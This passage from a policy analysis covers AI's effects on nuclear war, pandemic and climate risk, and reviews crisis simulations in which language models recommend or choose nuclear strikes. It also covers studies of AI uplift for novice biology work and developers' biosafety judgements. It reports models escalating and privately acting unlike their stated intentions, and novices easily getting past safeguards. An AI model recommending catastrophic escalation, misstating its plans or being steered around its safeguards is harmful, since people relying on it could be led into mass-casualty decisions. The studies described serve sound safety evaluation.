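Maas and colleagues describe six routes by which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and classify the resulting escalation using a typology from the security scholar James Johnson. Escalation is intentional if a leader knowingly escalates for advantage, inadvertent if a leader acts on wrong information, catalytic if a third party provokes a war between two others, and accidental if human and machine failures cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. The table pairs routes with kinds of escalation. Some pairings are inferences, because Maas and colleagues don't give one for every route.

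| Route | How it could lead to war | Kind of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| AI in launch decisions | A system orders a launch after a false alarm | Accidental |
| Pressure on human decisions | Leaders rush, or misjudge what a rival's AI can do | Inadvertent or accidental |
| AI in peripheral systems | A fault in a power grid or intelligence database spreads to nuclear forces | Accidental |
| Distorted information | Fabricated evidence suggests that an attack is coming | Inadvertent or catalytic |
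| AI-assisted cyberattacks on command systems | A break-in looks like the start of a first strike | Intentional, inadvertent or catalytic |
| Wider effects on stability | Better tracking makes a first strike look feasible, or racing states deploy unsafe systems | Intentional, inadvertent or accidental |

### AI in warning and launch systems

A nuclear command system includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the analysts who interpret their signals, the leaders who decide how to respond, and the links that carry orders to the weapons. Using AI to automate the whole chain is the most alarming possibility, but probably the least likely. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once officials activated it in a crisis, it could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors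 detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

Some American commentators have called for an AI version of Dead Hand, but senior US defence officials reject the idea, and Maas and colleagues found few states that seemed interested. The technology may also be poorly suited to the task, because machine-learning systems need many examples and militaries have few reliable images of rivals' mobile launchers.

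AI is more likely to help people interpret warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Software that compared satellite data with radar and other sources might have exposed the error sooner.

Even a good warning system can mislead people because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 36,500 on any given day, or about 1 per cent a year. The warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 3 per cent. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 22 per cent, but nearly four alarms in five would still be false.

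The effect on safety then depends on how leaders respond. An alarm from the better system is about eight times as likely to be real. If leaders became 20 times as likely to launch in response to an alarm, the risk of a mistaken launch would double, even with a tenth as many false alarms. Psychologists call such excessive trust in machines automation bias. Maas and colleagues add that extra automation and fail-safe devices sometimes increase risk by making a system more complicated and harder to understand.

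### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile launched from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detection, analysis and briefing use up part of that time. If they took 12 of the 30 minutes and AI cut them to 4, leaders would have 26 minutes to think instead of 18.

AI could also leave governments less time to resolve a crisis. If it helps both sides' conventional forces plan and attack faster, the crisis may reach the nuclear stage before diplomats can talk. Maas and colleagues point out that AI can have this effect before anyone deploys it. A government that believes its rival's AI can coordinate a sudden strike may rush its own decision, even if that belief is false.

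*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related danger, that officials who have to absorb a huge amount of information may come to depend on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with little thought. The AI would then in practice be making the decisions, even though a person still gave the orders.

### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

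AI might threaten deterrence directly if it could find the weapons needed for a second strike. Maas and colleagues suggest that cheaper and better naval drones could follow missile submarines. Drawing on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could undermine deterrence by 2040.

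In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani take seriously the threat AI poses to nuclear deterrence but expect deterrence to be hard to break. They consider whether AI could locate a rival's weapons, disable its command system, or improve missile defences enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. They think each approach faces severe practical limits, and that a country that won the AI race would still have to fear retaliation.

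Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. Navies mainly listen for them instead, but submarines have become very quiet. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean and a drone could detect it from 5 kilometres away. Covering the whole area at once would take about 127,000 drones. If AI doubled the detection range by picking out fainter sounds, the number would fall to about 32,000. Someone would still have to build the drones, power them and receive their signals from under water.

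Mobile launchers are easier to see but can move. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour during a missile's half-hour flight could end up anywhere within 25 kilometres of where a satellite last detected it. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every launcher. With a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one survived. Defenders can also use decoys, jam sensors and feed false data to the software that interprets them. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Geist, 2023) argues that AI may be as useful for deceiving an enemy as for finding one.

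The sceptics therefore seem right that AI won't make a reliable disarming strike possible soon. But war can become more likely even if deterrence survives. A government worried about its missiles might put them on higher alert, plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, let more commanders authorise their use, or build more of them. Each of these steps makes a successful first strike harder, but the first three also make a mistaken launch more likely. Even drones sent only to watch could cause alarm, since a defender might think they are scouting for an attack.

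### Attacks on command systems

If a state cannot destroy a rival's missiles, it could try to stop the rival from ordering a launch. AISI's tests show that AI models have quickly improved at breaking into simulated company networks, but they don't show that models could break into nuclear command systems, which governments protect much more carefully. In 2023, Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons.

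A cyberattack could cause a war even if the attacker never gains control of a missile. If one country breaks into a rival's network to disrupt its conventional forces, and that network also carries nuclear orders, the rival may think a nuclear strike is about to follow. The danger depends on how each country organises its forces. According to Maas and colleagues, China has nuclear forces that share equipment with conventional ones, while Britain's nuclear command system supports no conventional operations.

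Cyberattacks are also hard to trace quickly, so a third country or a terrorist group could attack one nuclear power and lead it to blame another. Fabricated messages or videos could have a similar effect if they appeared during a crisis. A rival's attack on an electricity grid or intelligence database could affect nuclear forces even if the attacker didn't intend it.

### Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

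AI could contribute to a nuclear war without being part of any weapon or warning system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate all others, and would also endanger them if it lost control of its most advanced system. They argue that its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop its AI project before it succeeded.

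Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

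A rough calculation shows why this could lead to nuclear war. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival's project will bring permanent domination, and considers that outcome half as bad as a nuclear war. If sabotage were certain to work, the government would rationally accept any risk of nuclear war below 10 per cent. If sabotage had an even chance of working, the limit would be 5 per cent. The government would be accepting these terrible odds based on a guess about its rival's research.

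*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that a state may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so it could miss a hidden project or bomb a harmless one. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, disputes the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it has to attack first and could lose its chance by waiting too long.

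Sabotage might also fail. Engineers can copy a trained model to many places in minutes, and a developer whose data centre has burned down still has its staff and methods. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that rivals will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, so making their behaviour predictable is better. That is a good argument for clear warnings and remote data centres, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

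The argument also depends on whether second-strike forces would survive. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that they would, a rival's lead in AI would be worrying but would not bring total domination, and a government would have much less reason to risk war over it. Governments therefore need to avoid exaggerating how much AI could weaken deterrence, because a false belief that a rival's AI will defeat it could be enough to provoke an attack.

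### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI systems behave in a crisis by having language models play leaders or advisers. Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments, in which a single model controlled all eight fictional countries in each run. On each of 14 turns, the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

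None of the models showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the simulation, and the simulated countries built up their armed forces even when unprovoked. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of actions by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. That version once justified an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now long out of date.

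*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

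At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning a strike on the other's homeland. Models reached full strategic war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents after choosing a less extreme step. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". No model made a concession, even when losing. Only 25 per cent of nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate.

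GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. Still, the result suggests that a model that shows restraint in an open-ended test may not do so when it is about to lose.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice on launching nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game in which a launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Five other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language. In a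 separate test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, telling it to reason in English raised its rate of launch recommendations from 40 to 93 per cent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a format closer to a policy briefing. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose an option for a named country. Changing the country, adding wording and running every prompt five times produced about 380,000 answers. Models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers to the escalation scenarios and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

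| Study | Task | Sample | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries interact for 14 turns | 5 models, 3 scenarios, 10 runs of each | None to about 7% of actions, depending on the model |
| Payne | Two rival leaders try to win a crisis | 3 models, 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | One decision, where a launch guarantees victory | 9 models, 4 languages, 3 scenarios, 30 runs of each | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the condition |
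| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice recommendation | 8 models, 76 escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its decisions, and the decisions were independent, about 47 per cent of games that long would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes largely from the set-up. Payne's players were trying to win a contest that offered many nuclear options, while Touchent deliberately made a launch the best move.

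### What do these games show about a real crisis?

The games can't show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models face no consequences, and the games leave out the people who would receive their advice. Touchent had to present the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so their results can't show whether people would have been more cautious. They also left out common responses such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they offered "none of the above" in a small follow-up test, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers.

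The results are more useful as evidence about the models' reliability. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a very different answer.

The models' advice also varied by country: on average, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes mentioned them. A model that is cautious in a crisis may be less cautious elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often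 than five of the seven other models.

Together, the studies are a good reason not to rely on a single model's advice or on a safety test run under one set of conditions. They provide less evidence about AI's effect on the probability of war, which would depend on whether officials asked these questions and what they did with the answers.

### How AI could reduce the risk

The most plausible benefit is better information. Geist and Lohn thought more accurate intelligence might strengthen stability, for example by showing that a rival's troop movements were an exercise. AI could also search for innocent explanations of an alarm, list non-nuclear options that a tired adviser might overlook, or find faults in warning software before a crisis. An AI adviser that always gave reasons against launching might be valuable even if it was often wrong, because a leader who wrongly hesitates can usually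 still retaliate if the country's second-strike forces are secure.

The simulations also give some grounds for optimism. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, models with safety training chose nuclear attacks far less often than the version of GPT-4 without it, so developers can evidently influence how readily a model recommends nuclear use. But nobody outside governments can check whether AI has already reduced false alarms, because states keep the performance of their warning systems secret.

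AI currently seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it. Fear of a rival's AI can make leaders act rashly even if the AI doesn't work, whereas a better warning system prevents war only if it works and leaders trust it to the right degree. This is a judgement about which effects depend on fewer conditions. No measurements support it, and a few well-designed warning systems could reverse it. The balance also matters for Ord's comparison of risks, because a war between great powers would make several other hazards worse.

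### Commitments to human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have said this in some form, while the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, when its delegate Manish Tewari said that the decision "should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

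States have found it harder to agree on a common text. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although all four say that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that the resolution covers whole command systems, while their own statements cover only that decision.

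Little had changed by the end of 2026. The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without consensus in May, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). In December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to guarantee human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

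A promise that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons rules out a fully automatic Dead Hand, which few governments seem to want, but it doesn't limit what AI may do before the decision. A government would still be keeping that promise if its president had eight minutes to approve a single option written by a machine. To reduce the other risks, governments would also have to agree on how they use AI in analysis and warning. For instance, they could require that sensors running different software confirm any alarm, or agree to keep drones and hackers away from one another's nuclear forces.

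## Does AI make pandemics more or less likely?

A pandemic can start when a pathogen passes from animals to people, or through a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. AI might help an attacker make a pathogen, and it might make laboratory work safer or more dangerous. It could also help people detect and treat an outbreak, whatever caused it.

### Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents

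AI probably has little effect on how often animal viruses infect people. Marani and colleagues used records from four centuries of epidemics to estimate the chance of a pandemic like Covid at about 2 per cent a year (*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, 2021). AI models might help health agencies decide which farms and markets to watch by predicting which animal viruses could spread among people, but nobody has shown that this has prevented a pandemic. AI has more effect on how far a natural outbreak spreads and how many people it kills.

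*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2023) reports 309 infections and 16 escapes. Many other accidents probably went unpublished. Few escapes spread far, but many scientists think an influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely resembled strains from the early 1950s.

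The number of lab accidents depends on how many risky experiments people do and how often those experiments go wrong. AI could increase the number of experiments by making research cheaper and drawing in people with little training. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, or let robots handle the pathogens. If experiments tripled and the accident rate halved, there would be 50 per cent more accidents. Nobody has measured either change, so it isn't clear whether AI makes accidents more or less likely.

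### How AI could help an attacker

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people want to carry them out. Those who do seldom have the expertise and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was well funded and had trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground used sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

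Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford researcher quoted by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, distinguishes two kinds of AI tool. Chat models mainly make misuse easier, because they can explain biology to people without training and help them when experiments fail. Biological design tools, which generate proteins or genomes instead of text, mainly help people who already have skills. They could make it possible to create pathogens worse than any seen so far.

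Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in the course material, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI to increase that number by orders of magnitude. If one in a million had the motive, as in the earlier illustration, a tenfold increase would raise the chance that at least one of them has it from about 3 to 26 per cent, while an increase to 40,000 would raise it only to about 4 per cent. The danger from chat models therefore depends heavily on uplift, which is how much more successful people are at a task with AI than without it.

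### Tests of virology knowledge

The most widely used measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what went wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave parts of it to three dozen leading virologists, who scored 22 per cent on average. The latest AI models scored 55 to 61 per cent without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026).

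Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use this knowledge. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on computer-based problems from eight sets of tests. Some could use several leading AI models as well as the internet, while others had only the internet. The table shows the average scores on two of the tests, the second of which covers laboratory work with human pathogens.

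| Group | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |

Across all the tests, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. The AI companies' safeguards seem to have made little difference, since about 90 per cent of the participants using AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

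The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Only ten of the novices, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI also made no clear difference on a long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper, so it may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right information quickly.

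A good score also doesn't show that someone could make a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer, describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The developer used only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of AI's effect on laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet and the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic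 sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

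AI did not help more people finish the core sequence. It seems to have helped with growing cells, which people using AI also did about six days sooner, although the difference between the full groups fell just short of statistical significance. People using AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Few people finished, so the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.3 times, and the range again included no effect.

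The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The models' mistakes may explain much of the disappointing result. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Beginners would struggle to notice such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone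 do them.

The trial may underestimate what a determined novice could do with AI today. Its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those given AI never showed a model a picture of their work. The models are also now more than a year old. But the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

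### Developers' judgements

AI developers began applying stronger biological safeguards in 2025, and their judgements about newer models have become more worried.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out significant help to people with basic training |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's next models | Expected to give meaningful help to novices with basic training |
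| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Strong on known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Below the threshold for novel weapons, but a much less clear case than earlier models |

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) gives the company's judgement of Opus 4, and *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reports OpenAI's judgement of its next models. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make bioweapons, though it was unsure how limited.

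The evidence for these judgements comes partly from trials on paper. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that more than a dozen experts tested the model and gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift. They found that it saved time but didn't consistently offer new insights. In another trial, people using the model wrote virology protocols with an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The remaining errors were still enough to spoil the plans, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

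Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 lists biological testing with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. OpenAI works with CAISI and Britain's AISI. These outside testers can contribute evidence, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

Developers have responded mainly by limiting who can use their models' strongest biological abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain biological tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet people who want to use advanced abilities.

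### Why the trial and the judgements seem to conflict

The conflict is sharpest for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic restricted the model because it might help novices make weapons. Novices in the trial had access to that model without its biological safety filters, yet they did no better at the core sequence.

This is partly a difference in the burden of proof. A company that can't rule out a danger hasn't shown that the danger exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a model gives attackers no useful help, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills a million people. The most likely outcome is no deaths, but the expected toll is 50,000, so strong safeguards make sense. A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't rule out the danger, especially if it had little chance of detecting a real difference.

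The two kinds of evidence also measure different abilities. Developers have relied heavily on knowledge tests, written plans and expert ratings, which don't measure the manual skill needed in a laboratory. The trial seems a better guide to what novices can do. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial says he thinks it shows that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from the knowledge tests, but he warns that trials may underestimate what people could achieve with more practice and better software.

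The trial provides almost no evidence on how much AI helps trained biologists, and most of the evidence comes from the developers' tests. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same unreliable model may be more useful to an expert than to a beginner. The METR post calls for trials with experts but says they would probably be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

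Any such trial will also struggle to keep up with new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during it. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker knowledge tests still predict laboratory results.

### Tools that design biology

Specialised tools are the main reason to think that AI could increase the maximum harm a pandemic could cause. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (November 2026). These viruses can't infect people, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out, and phages may become useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. But the result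 shows that AI can now design a working virus that didn't exist in nature.

A pandemic virus would be much harder to design. It would have to infect human cells, survive the immune system and pass easily from person to person, and no laboratory test reliably predicts how well a new virus will spread among people. Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that models built for biology could change this, according to a Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis on enikos.gr.

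These tools are also harder to control than chat models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of them are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't watch for suspicious use or withdraw access later, as the companies behind chat models can. States with weapons programmes may benefit most, because they already have laboratories and trained staff. Anthropic's models recently received requests about pathogens that appeared to come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr.

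Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) also finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own. That is reassuring about the present, but biological attacks were so rare before AI that a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for decades.

### Screening and early detection

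Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker who has already got the knowledge from AI. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that suppliers' software couldn't reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and that patches greatly improved detection. Suppliers will need to keep updating their software as design tools improve, and updates won't address the suppliers and older machines that the new American rules don't cover.

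Detecting an outbreak early helps whatever its origin. If infections double every three days, responding nine days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. AI can search news reports, hospital records and genetic samples for unusual patterns. Radical Numerics, a start-up, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This could be useful in a remote clinic, but the company's own claim is weak evidence that the model would detect a new disease.

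Experience with Covid suggests that earlier detection isn't enough. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019 but rated its seriousness at only 3 out of 5. About half an hour later, human editors at the ProMED alert service published a more detailed warning. A better system might have rated the seriousness correctly, but it could not have made Chinese officials disclose what they knew. They didn't confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

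### Faster vaccines and antibodies

AI can speed up the design of medicines. When the Omicron variant made several Covid antibodies ineffective, Desautels and colleagues used machine learning and large computer simulations to repair one of them, choosing 376 candidates from more than 10^17 possible designs (*Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*, 2024). The best candidate worked against Omicron and protected animals. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had AI agents plan much of the research. The agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments), two of which bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests.

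AI may also help scientists prepare for mutations in a virus. In *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (2023), Thadani and colleagues trained a model on pre-Covid data and found that it predicted many of the mutations that later helped the virus avoid antibodies. An attacker might also find such predictions useful, but vaccine makers have more ways to use them, since they can test a vaccine against likely variants before they appear.

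Design was a very small part of the time it took to make a Covid vaccine. The table shows the progress of Moderna's.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | The final trial begins, with about 30,000 people |
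| 16 November | Moderna announces the first results |
| 18 December | The US regulator authorises the vaccine |

The whole process took 342 days, and AI that produced the design instantly would have saved two days. The final trial couldn't compare its two groups until enough participants had caught Covid, and the first results came after 95 infections. AI could help choose trial sites and find volunteers, but it can't make a side effect appear sooner.

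Manufacture and distribution were slow too. Pfizer cut its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because of problems with raw materials. By the end of 2021 more than half the world's population had received a Covid vaccine dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Much of this gap was due to rich countries' purchases and weak health services, and better biological research would not have changed either.

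The virus can easily spread widely before this process is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Omicron infected about half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Regulators didn't approve the first vaccines adapted to it until August 2022, nearly nine months after scientists identified it, even though developers already had a working vaccine to modify.

AI could save much more time where design is the difficulty. Moderna worked so quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, whereas HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of research. Scientists could also use AI to design vaccines against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, then complete the early safety trials and arrange the factories. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and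 Anthropic to develop medicines and vaccines with AI and to prevent the use of AI for weapons. The money will probably save more lives if some of it goes to slow steps such as trials and manufacturing.

### The effect on each kind of outbreak

The evidence suggests that AI affects the risk of deliberate release most, and that it raises that risk. The increase looks modest for novices, at least with the models of 2025, and is probably larger for skilled people and states, though nobody has measured this in a laboratory. AI should reduce deaths from natural outbreaks more than it reduces the number of outbreaks, but the benefit will stay limited until trials, manufacture and distribution also become faster. The evidence doesn't show whether AI makes laboratory accidents more or less likely.

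How these effects compare depends on how severe the pandemic is. On Ord's 2020 estimates, engineered pandemics carry more than 300 times as much existential risk as natural ones, so a rise of just 0.3 per cent in the engineered risk would add as much existential risk as eliminating natural pandemics would remove. But natural pandemics on the scale of Covid are fairly likely within a lifetime, and even slightly faster vaccines could save a great many people. AI could therefore reduce the expected deaths from pandemics in most decades while making the worst pandemics more likely.

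## Does AI help or hinder the response to climate change?

AI adds to greenhouse gas emissions by using electricity, and it can reduce them by making power grids, vehicles and food production cleaner. Both effects are probably small compared with total emissions. AI could affect the climate much more by changing how fast economies grow, how quickly clean technologies improve, or whether a country tries to cool the planet artificially. Nobody has good estimates of these larger effects.

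### How dangerous is climate change?

Most researchers who have estimated the risk think climate change is unlikely to destroy humanity's potential directly. Ord estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000 over a century. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues object that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, and call the possibility of collapse or extinction a "dangerously underexplored topic". They point out that climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. In *Climate change* (2022), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper, Kemp says the possible rise in temperature has a "fat tail", a wide range of unlikely but potentially extreme outcomes.

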